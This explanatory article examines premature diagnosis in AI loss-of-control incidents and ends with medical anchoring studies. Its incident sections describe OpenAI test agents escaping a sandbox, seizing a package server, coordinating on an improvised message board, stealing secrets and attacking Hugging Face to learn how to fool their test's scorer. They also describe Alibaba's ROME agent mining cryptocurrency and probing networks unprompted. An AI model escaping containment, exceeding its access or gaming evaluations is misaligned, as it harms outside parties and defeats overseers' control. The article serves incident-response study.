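# Premature diagnosis in a possible AI loss-of-control incident

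## What is a premature diagnosis in an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, comes close to causing it, or behaves in a way its operators neither intended nor understand. Responders are the people in a company or government who detect the problem, investigate it, contain it and decide what to do next. They need an explanation to act on almost from the first minute, because choosing whether to wake the security team or the engineers who run the model depends on an assumption about the cause. Their working diagnosis is the explanation they are currently acting on.

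A diagnosis is premature when responders stop looking for alternatives before they have tested it. It may still be correct, as when a team blames a faulty update because of one log line and happens to be right. Responders can dismiss an AI system acting outside human control as a bug, or announce that an AI has escaped when somebody mistyped a firewall rule. The opposite error, called vagabonding, is to move from one explanation to the next without testing any of them.

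### What counts as loss of control

The most serious problem responders may face is loss of control. The phrase has several loose senses and one strict one, which comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report applies the term when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens a customer does not qualify, because its operator can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a scenario: the system has capabilities that could undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it can do so. They focus on active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, rather than the passive kind, where people gradually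 lose control by relying too heavily on AI.

Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passive loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, requires only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with consequences that could be catastrophic. The broadest wording is in a US Senate bill of September 2025, summarised in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The bill's definition covers an AI system that acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a coding assistant that edits a file its user had put off limits.

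Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and found no consensus. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They argue that vague definitions encourage people to raise false alarms and make real early warnings harder to recognise. In cybersecurity, "loss of control" can also refer to unauthorised access to personal data, and in car safety to a skid. Two people on the same emergency call could therefore agree that they have lost control but mean different things.

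People already diagnose AI incidents prematurely. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers saw this as a first real-world loss of control (in a looser sense, since OpenAI could still shut the models down). In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a security professor said that the agent had not "gone rogue" at all.

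### Where the diagnosis comes in

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) is working on a coding job inside a company's test environment. At 2:10 a.m., a monitoring tool flags a connection from that environment to an unfamiliar outside server. The connection used a password that nobody had issued to the agent.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out the stages that plans for such events generally share: detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery. They closely follow the standard sequence for computer security incidents in a 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On paper, the diagnosis belongs to verification, when responders check whether the alert is real and what kind of event lies behind it. In practice it comes in at every stage:

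- **Detection.** The monitoring tool files the alert under "suspicious login", so it lands with the security desk and not with the people who know the agent.
- **Containment.** Responders pick steps to stop the incident spreading. Cancelling the password stops a thief who has only that password; it does little about an agent that can find another.
- **Removal.** They delete or repair whatever they hold responsible. If they have the wrong culprit, the cause stays where it was.
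- **Recovery.** They restore service and close the ticket, and the diagnosis on it becomes the precedent for the next alert of the same sort.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and holds that the response should still work when both work badly. That is hard to reconcile with the framework, in which the response depends on the diagnosis. For accidental loss of control, such as systems interacting faster than people can supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops designed for a quick reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial loss of control, where a system works against its overseers, the measures escalate and stay in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting them early would restore the conditions in which the trouble began, and the system may have left dormant copies on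 other machines.

So responders who mistake an adversarial case for an accident will reset too soon. If they make the reverse mistake at the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, they may shut down power infrastructure over a fault that a restart would have fixed. Gruetzemacher writes only about catastrophes, but responders to the 2:10 alert face the same choice in a smaller incident. They also have little guidance on how alarmed to be. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

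### Nine explanations of one alert

In medicine, a differential diagnosis is an explicit list of competing explanations, with the evidence that would tell them apart. One for the 2:10 alert might look like this.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | A bug sends traffic to the wrong address with the wrong password | The same traffic appears when no agent is running |
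| Misconfiguration | An engineer loaded the wrong password and left an outside route open | The change log shows both edits |
| Outside intruder | A stranger broke in and works from the agent's environment | Commands that are missing from the agent's own log |
| Insider | An employee uses legitimate access to move data out | The activity follows one person's working sessions |
| User misusing the model | Somebody told the agent to attack the server | The request is in the prompt history |
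| Agent mistaken about its scope | Vague instructions; the agent treats the server as part of the job | Its log describes the connection as allowed, and it stops when corrected |
| Agent knowingly exceeding its scope | The instructions forbid outside connections and the agent finds a way round | Its log mentions the ban, or it disguises the traffic |
| Several agents acting together | One agent finds the password and another uses it | Messages or files pass between runs that should be separate |
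| A mixture | An outsider plants instructions on a web page and the agent follows them | The behaviour starts just after the agent reads the page |

An alert alone does little to distinguish an AI system acting without authorisation from a human intruder. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and odd calls to other software among the signs of an AI system acquiring resources without authorisation. Security teams watch for the same signs to detect human intruders.

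An agent "knowingly" exceeds its scope if the limit appears in its instructions or working notes and it acts against the limit anyway. Like the capability definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rest on a system's observable outputs and their effects, this definition assumes nothing about consciousness.

Incidents with mixed causes are easy to miss because each cause looks like a complete explanation. The example in the table is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and they hijack the agent that reads them. If a team traces the attacker and stops there, the agent stays in service and will follow the next hidden instruction.

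Loss of control is not in the table because it describes how far an incident has gone, whatever its cause. Stix and colleagues describe two kinds of trigger, misalignment (the system pursues something its developers did not intend) and what they call pure malfunction. Bengio and colleagues add that a person could deliberately direct a system to undermine control. A bug, a misaligned system or a malicious user could therefore each lead to loss of control, though most of the time none of them will. Responders who have found the cause still have to determine whether they can stop the resulting incident.

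### How an explanation sticks

Four terms for what goes wrong are easy to confuse. Anchoring is the influence of a first value or idea on later judgements. Suppose the first message about the 2:10 alert reads "looks like three machines", and estimates for the rest of the night stay between three and six, although the logs would support an estimate of forty.

Premature closure happens when investigators stop looking for other explanations before testing the leading one. For example, an engineer might find an open firewall rule and close the ticket without reading the agent's log.

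People with confirmation bias keep searching, but they look for evidence that fits what they already think and give it more weight when they find it. For example, an investigator who suspects an intruder searches the login records for foreign addresses, finds one, and does not check whether the agent's ordinary work produces them too.

Lock-in is a result, while the other three are habits of judgement. A working diagnosis is locked in when it stays in place after responders had access to evidence that should have changed it. For example, on the second day a colleague posts the agent's log in the incident channel. The log contains a quotation of the ban on outside connections, followed by a description of a way round it, but the team keeps resetting passwords. Lock-in can result from any of the three habits, from a message lost in a shift handover, or from a director having already told the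 press it was hackers. A similar concept in industrial safety is fixation error, in which someone operating a plant, vehicle or patient monitor fails to revise an assessment as contrary signs accumulate.

### Testing for lock-in

Calling a diagnosis locked in is an accusation. To test it, a reviewer needs to establish what evidence was available, to whom and when, and whether it should have changed the diagnosis.

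Investigators can answer most of the first three parts from time-stamped messages and access records. "To whom" matters because the remedy depends on it. If the night engineer had read the agent's log and the incident lead had not, the responders as a group had the evidence, and the diagnosis was locked in. But the remedy is to change how responders pass on messages, since training the lead to be more open-minded would not have helped.

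Deciding when evidence should change the diagnosis takes judgement, but some arithmetic can help. Suppose the team has good reason to think misconfiguration is 20 times as likely as an agent knowingly exceeding its scope. It then learns that when the first connection failed, a second attempt followed by a different route. Suppose that is eight times as probable if the agent is exceeding its scope as it is under misconfiguration. Dividing the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives 20 / 8 = 2.5, so the odds are now 2.5 to 1 in favour of misconfiguration. The team should be much less confident, but it has no reason yet to switch. A second clue of the same strength lowers the figure to about 0.3, or roughly 3 to 1 in favour of the agent exceeding its scope, and the diagnosis should now change. The team is locked in if it still holds to misconfiguration at this point, though doing so after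 the first clue was reasonable.

Real responders seldom have such numbers, and two clues from the same log entry may count as only one piece of evidence. The starting odds are also debatable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, which is a good reason not to start with that explanation on the basis of one strange connection. An agent overstepping its permissions deserves higher starting odds because it is a much smaller event, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to cases of AI systems acquiring resources without authorisation.

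Reviews are also prone to hindsight bias, because people who know how something ended tend to overrate how predictable the ending was. A reviewer who knows that the agent was at fault will be inclined to start from odds of 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and to treat the second connection attempt as nearly conclusive evidence. The responders then look obtuse even though they were reasoning well at the time. The reviewer also reads the six relevant alerts one after another, whereas the responders saw them over three weeks among several hundred irrelevant ones. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but this leaves open the harder question of whether they should have.

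An organisation under criticism can also use hindsight bias as an excuse, since it has an incentive to call each missed sign ambiguous. A fairer review would reconstruct, hour by hour, what information the responders had and ask assessors who do not know the outcome to assess it. It would also include some incidents that ended harmlessly, because teams that ignored good evidence but happened to be right would otherwise never be reviewed.

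### Believing an explanation and acting on it

If the odds are 20 to 1 against the agent knowingly exceeding its scope, nobody on the team should believe that it is, but they may still be right to pause it. Suppose a pause costs C in lost work whatever the cause, and prevents damage of H if the agent is knowingly exceeding its scope. If the probability of that is p, pausing is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / H. If the lost work is worth $10,000 and the damage would be $1 million, the threshold is 1%. Odds of 20 to 1 against make p about 4.8%, assuming the only other explanation is a bad setting. The team should therefore pause the agent while still thinking that a bad setting is the most likely cause.

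Acting on an explanation provisionally means taking the step it calls for while treating it as unproven. Responders who insist on believing an explanation before they act will wait too long whenever the dangerous explanation is also the unlikely one. But every needless pause makes people slower to respect the next one, and the calculation leaves out this effect unless C is defined broadly enough to include it. People also tend to start believing an explanation once they have acted on it. After a team has spent a night replacing every password in the company, "stolen password" starts to feel like a finding, and colleagues who see only the replacements will take it for one. It helps to record the action and the belief separately. The ticket for the 2:10 alert could record that the team has paused the agent in case it is out of bounds, that it thinks a misconfiguration is more likely, and that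 nobody has read the agent's log yet.

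## Has it happened in real AI incidents?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They investigated several of these signs, fixed what seemed to be broken, and let the testing continue. Whether that counts as a premature diagnosis depends on who knew what and when. The public record is unusually good on when events happened, but has rather little information about who knew of them at the time.

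OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. It wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards in the versions customers use. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could fetch software packages from one internal server, where most of the trouble began.

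### From the first notes to the restart

On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get and left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the board and that there was internet access the rules did not allow. OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, but neither explains how the team interpreted its discovery or whom it told.

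The next sign came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged a port sweep inside the research network. A port sweep, in which a machine tries many connection points on other machines to see which ones respond, is a common first step in a break-in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff "determined" this, which suggests that they had the final say. OpenAI says they "advised" it, and does not name anyone who took the advice.

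The responders had identified the agents as the source, but they seem to have missed how much access the agents had gained. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server the day before the alert. They kept those rights until 4 July, when the volume of their activity took the server down.

The next investigation began on 5 July, when staff restoring the server noticed odd activity and opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised account and other evidence of unauthorised administrator access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early the next morning, with the known route to administrator rights blocked and tighter limits on what agents could request from it. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

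The rebuild repaired the server quickly and competently, but it also accidentally erased the message board from the working system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the erasure a side effect. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed, and nobody yet understood what it implied about containment or the agents' behaviour.

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. An observer could have taken this as proof that the fix worked, but it held for only a few hours of renewed testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the earliest relevant run began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. Wijk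 and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert between 8 and 19 July. In those eleven days roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company says the version it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also says it used its knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective reviews, and a monitor tuned on an incident tends to do well on that incident.

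Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July because of unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud stores and took control of a machine underneath the sandbox. The responders still had no indication that any of this involved Hugging Face.

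OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face for help. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) picks out this exchange as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a timeline built from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

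OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, before it was fully contained. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### What Hugging Face thought it was facing

For Hugging Face the incident was an intrusion from outside, and much of its first diagnosis was right. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of 16 July, the company described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It had run AI agents of its own over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and in hours they did analysis that would usually take days. Commercial AI models refused to help with the analysis, because their safeguards could not tell a defender studying attack code from an attacker writing it, so the company used an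 open-weight model on its own machines. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone can then run it without supervision.)

The notice was wrong about who was behind the agents. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered them, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards. Either way, the company added, "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". Both possibilities assume that somebody had chosen a model and directed it at Hugging Face, and neither covers agents that had escaped from a laboratory's own test.

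At least one clue pointed to a laboratory's cybersecurity test. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be built on a framework for security research, which such a test would use. But criminals can use such a framework too, and Hugging Face also said in its notice that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The server name was a much better clue, but neither company has said when Hugging Face's investigators found it or how they first interpreted it.

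The mistake did Hugging Face little harm. The company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, started replacing credentials and called the police, and it would have done most of that whoever was responsible. The mistake may have delayed OpenAI's response. When the two companies were in touch on 17 July, Hugging Face had a description of the attack and OpenAI was running the AI systems responsible, but the runs continued for another two days.

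Hugging Face could also have overestimated the effect of its countermeasures. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some process outside the agents' control ended those runs. The attack had largely subsided by the time Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. From what it could see, Hugging Face would have had difficulty distinguishing the effect of its countermeasures from that of the earlier stoppage.

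### Why the agents did it

Once both companies knew whose agents these were, the next question was what the agents had been trying to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. In the timeline, Hugging Face judged that the agent had wanted to cheat and had broken in to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own". OpenAI had already said much the same, and the press adopted this explanation. Fortune (2026) described agents looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it set the command to simulate the action without carrying it out.

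Everything Hugging Face could see was consistent with an attempt to steal solutions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. But the company was working from logs of the agents' actions, mostly without their reasoning, and it was careful to call its conclusion an inference.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that they raided Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked and how to fool it. Records of other ExploitGym runs might show how the scorer had treated them. To pass a task, an agent has to submit a flag, a secret string that it should only be able to obtain by breaking into the target program. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they already had the answers.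 But they believed, from the published ExploitGym paper, that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Many of them had tasks that may have had no honest solution. In OpenAI's testing, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

They had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and classify their motives. Each agent could have more than one. The model tagged 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it, 89 as wanting a solution or records of earlier attempts, 66 as hoping for useful credentials, 44 as exploring opportunistically and 25 as carrying out another agent's assignment. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions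 or earlier attempts for roughly 30%.

These figures are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two leading motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent reading old transcripts could have either one. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Some agents had no definite plan at all. One of the main coordinators reasoned that even if every earlier attempt had failed, "logs could have novel exploration". The July explanation therefore still holds for a sizeable minority of the agents, but the attack involved more than one agent and more than one aim.

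OpenAI has not settled on one version either. Its technical report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Its shorter account, published the same day, repeats this but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. They were mistaken, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. The agents could have submitted their computed answers on the first night and passed.

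The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. If the agents were trying to get answers, hiding the answers would help, and an agent that had found one would probably stop. If they were trying to get past a scorer, they would continue even after finding the right answer, and they would also have a reason to tamper with the transcripts that investigators later rely on.

Revising the account was good practice, provided that readers can see the revision. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that an edit replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. He argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting if the organisation dates them, because a dated correction records what the organisation knew and when.

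### Lock-in, lost information or accepted risk

There are three ways to read OpenAI's handling of the signs before 8 July. The responders may have kept believing an explanation after the evidence had undermined it. The evidence may never have reached the people who made the decisions. Or somebody may have recognized the danger and decided the risk was worth taking.

OpenAI attributes the restart to lost information, and that explanation fits 5 to 7 July well. By the end of June, the message board was known to the team that noticed it in May and to the responders who traced the port sweep. The leaders who ran the July response had not heard of it, or at least had not grasped what it meant. That mattered because the agents had reached the internet in May through one flaw in the server and had taken the server over in June through another. A leader who knew both facts would have had good reason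 to expect a third flaw and to ask what was driving the agents to look for them. For a leader who knew only about the June takeover, the sensible course was to fix the server and carry on.

There are reasons to be wary of this explanation. It is the most comfortable one for the company, because it places the fault in communication channels rather than in anyone's judgement. Nobody independent has checked it, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI responded. It also does not explain 27 June, when the people who knew about the board were the same people who advised letting the run continue.

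The responders more likely underestimated the risk than knowingly accepted it. Their advice is easy to understand. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so agents that scan a network look like they are doing their job in slightly the wrong place. If the responders trusted the sandbox, the harm they could foresee was disruption inside a research network, which might not have seemed serious enough to justify abandoning the run. But to accept the risk knowingly, they would have had to consider that the agents might get out and attack somebody else, and OpenAI has published nothing to show that anyone did. OpenAI also said that the implications were not yet understood on 5 July, which suggests that they were not understood on 27 June either.

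The restart on 7 July was a more ordinary accepted risk. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI approved resuming the experiments, and whoever approves a restart after a patch accepts that the patch may be incomplete. But if the approver had heard only about a flaw in a server, they may have been judging the wrong risk.

The remaining question is whether the diagnosis was locked in. The 5 July diagnosis, that something had compromised a server, was correct but did little to explain why agents had attacked the server. Other people at the same company had evidence about that, but it is hard to judge whether this evidence should have changed the diagnosis. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should" have. If "should" is right, the diagnosis was locked in, mostly because people did not pass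 on what they knew.

There is the least evidence for stubbornness, meaning that people explained away what they saw. On 19 and 20 July the responders began stopping the runs within hours, and they accepted that their own models had attacked Hugging Face as soon as the credentials matched. Between 8 and 19 July they received no alert that could have changed their minds, which was a failure of detection.

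OpenAI's inquiry of 17 July is harder to excuse. OpenAI had recently run tens of thousands of hacking agents, and less than two weeks earlier it had found one of its own servers under somebody else's control. When it then read that a swarm of autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked whether it was among the victims. Its logs contained traffic from its agents to Hugging Face as far back as May, when agents in separate research had used other people's leaked credentials to create pages there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity with the later attack, but that activity would have been a reason to check whether its own agents were involved. Still, Hugging Face had described a hostile attacker, and the people who wrote on 17 July may have been responsible for customer data and known nothing about ExploitGym. The connection is also much easier to see in hindsight.

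### What the public record leaves out

All of this is inferred from what people did, because OpenAI has published almost nothing about what they thought. It has released no ticket from 27 June and no message from the on-call staff giving their reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how long the staff discussed stopping the run, or whether anyone disagreed. On 5 July someone may have asked whether the agents would try again and failed to persuade the others.

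OpenAI's wording may also overstate what the responders knew. It wrote in August that responders on 27 June had linked the sweep to agents using an "improvised message board". The company knew about the message board by August, but in June the responders may have seen only that agents were writing odd files to a server, and the writer of the August account may have added the name. If so, the responders' advice looks more reasonable.

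Press accounts leave out these gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team knew, but it is disputed whether the company knew in any sense that could have affected a decision. The headline also goes further than OpenAI, which conceded that an earlier response was possible but did not say it would have prevented the breach.

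Some of the missing information may still come out, because in August OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. The changes it has announced hint at what it thinks went wrong. They include clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and on who may stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responders had traced the sweep of 27 June to real agents doing something nobody had intended, so it was not a false alarm. If the rule had existed and somebody had rated the alert that severe, the run should have stopped that day.

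### A diagnosis that did change

Something similar happened at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, while its researchers were training an agent called ROME to carry out tasks on a computer. According to their technical report, the company's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden traffic from the training servers. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers took it for a conventional security incident, either a misconfigured network or an outside intruder.

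Then the alerts came back, at irregular intervals and across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training traces, which record each step the agent took. The forbidden traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. ROME had been producing the traffic without being told to.

That comparison worked because the rival explanations predicted different timing for the alerts. A badly configured network or an intruder would be unlikely to trigger them only while the agent was running code. The team also had both sets of records, and the alerts continued until someone compared them. If there had been only one burst, the team might well have attributed it to a configuration error.

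In the ROME case, Alibaba's researchers first blamed the wrong cause and later corrected themselves. OpenAI's responders correctly identified the agents as responsible on 27 June, in what seems to have been their first investigation, but this helped them little. They found it reassuring, presumably because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. A list of possible causes would not have helped them much. They needed to ask what else would be true if agents were willing to turn a package server into a message board.

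ROME is weaker evidence than it might seem, however, because the account comes from a team that found the actual cause. Teams that never made the comparison would have no such correction to report. The ROME team also does not say how long its first diagnosis lasted.

### Incidents outside the search

A reviewer who favors no particular explanation can still miss an incident by looking in too few places. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed sessions from its own evaluations and at first missed a fourth incident because it had left some sessions out of the review. Reading the included sessions more carefully would not have revealed it.

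Wijk and colleagues ran into the same difficulty at OpenAI. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. The selection was also biased, because a search for signs of intrusion mostly returns agents that were intruding and tends to miss those that were working on the scorer. For the third visit OpenAI selected transcripts by a simpler criterion, whether the agent had touched the message board, and the total rose to about 1,300.

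This time the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were before relying on them. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, searched the transcripts for where an agent had written each one, and found 93. For Anthropic, the equivalent test would have been to pick sessions at random from a complete list of everything it had run and count how many its reviewers had been given.

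## How does a first diagnosis harden in medicine?

Unlike the study of AI incidents, medicine has thousands of similar cases in which somebody eventually learned the right answer. Researchers have used these cases to work out how a first diagnosis hardens. Somebody gives the patient a label early on, such as "heart failure", and the label influences which tests the doctor orders. When the results come back, the doctor tends to read them as fitting the label, and at the end of the shift passes the label on to the next team as a fact about the patient.

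The evidence for this sequence is uneven. A study of more than 100,000 hospital visits supports the claim about tests, and experiments with family doctors support the claim about reading results. The evidence on handovers is thinner.

### Where the label comes from

Sometimes the label reaches the doctor before the patient does. In a 2025 case report, *An Unexpected Cause of Shock in a Trauma Patient with Hemodynamic Instability*, a young woman fell on ice and was transferred from another hospital in shock. A trauma alert had gone ahead of her, so the emergency team assumed she was bleeding, but she had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. She too had blamed the ice, and only later thought she might have felt dizzy before she fell.

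Doctors also base diagnoses on their memory of recent cases. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* describes experiments in which doctors who had recently dealt with one disease mistook a later, similar-looking case for the same disease.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tested how a misleading clue affects diagnosis and whether its position matters. They gave 58 medical students 12 short written cases, using a method that Silvia Mamede, one of the team, had already tried on qualified doctors in training. Some cases contained a vivid detail, either at the beginning or at the end, that pointed to the wrong disease. For instance, one patient had cirrhosis of the liver, but the text mentioned an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier.

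Without the misleading detail, the students scored an average of 0.27, where 1 is a correct diagnosis. They scored 0.17 when the detail came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. They also read about a tenth faster when it came at the beginning, which saves around eight seconds on a 150-word case. Al Essa and colleagues believe this is the first direct measurement of premature closure. They interpret it to mean that the students had settled on an answer and put less effort into the rest of the case.

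That may be right, but the experiment's design made such a result likely. The instructions told students to work as quickly as possible because "the first impression is often correct". The students had not begun clinical training, and they got most of the cases wrong even without a distraction. A misleading detail reduced their accuracy, but the difference between an early detail and a late one was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that such a detail does more harm at the start. Al Essa and colleagues also concede that students who read on only to confirm their first idea would have sped up too. Inexperience is not the whole explanation, however, since *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* draws on a similar experiment in which qualified doctors in training also did worse on cases with a misleading detail.

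### Three letters in a triage note

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) provides the best evidence from real hospitals. It studied patients with congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, who came to an emergency department short of breath. Their breathlessness may come from worsening heart failure, but it could also come from a pulmonary embolism, which can be fatal and calls for different tests.

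In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit before the doctor sees the patient. The nurse may write "shortness of breath" or something like "SOB/CHF", where CHF stands for congestive heart failure. Every patient in the study already had a diagnosis of heart failure on record, so "CHF" added nothing to their known history.

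Ly and colleagues analysed 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018. The note mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits (4.1%). They adjusted for age, earlier clots, recent surgery, cancer, the severity of the heart failure and other factors. They also, in effect, compared patients who had seen the same doctor.

| Outcome, after adjustment | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
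|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Given a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

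When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for embolism about a third less often and ordered more tests for heart failure. But within 30 days they had diagnosed about as many clots in these patients as in the others, so the heart failure label had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about embolism. Doctors acted as if the ratio were well below 1, which would have been sensible if nurses had used the label for patients who were less likely to have a clot.

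The label also seems to have delayed the diagnosis. Of the embolisms that were eventually diagnosed, emergency doctors caught roughly one in five during the visit when the note did not mention heart failure, but only about one in fifteen when it did. This comparison depends on very few people, though. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism during 0.05% of labelled visits, or in about two patients. At the rate for everyone else, they would have diagnosed ten or eleven. The finding about testing is much firmer, because several hundred labelled patients had the tests.

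The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned the labels at random. The patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been ill with it for longer and had fewer of the recorded risk factors for a clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for those differences, and a matched sample gave similar results, but a doctor also sees things that the database leaves out, such as swelling in both legs. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably also tell the doctor, who may then be anchoring on the patient's words rather than the note.

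The 30-day figure is not conclusive either. Its confidence interval includes the possibility that the labelled patients' risk was about a fifth lower than the others', which might justify some of the reduction in testing. The figure also counts only the clots that somebody eventually looked for. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they think anchoring explains only a small part of late embolism diagnosis.

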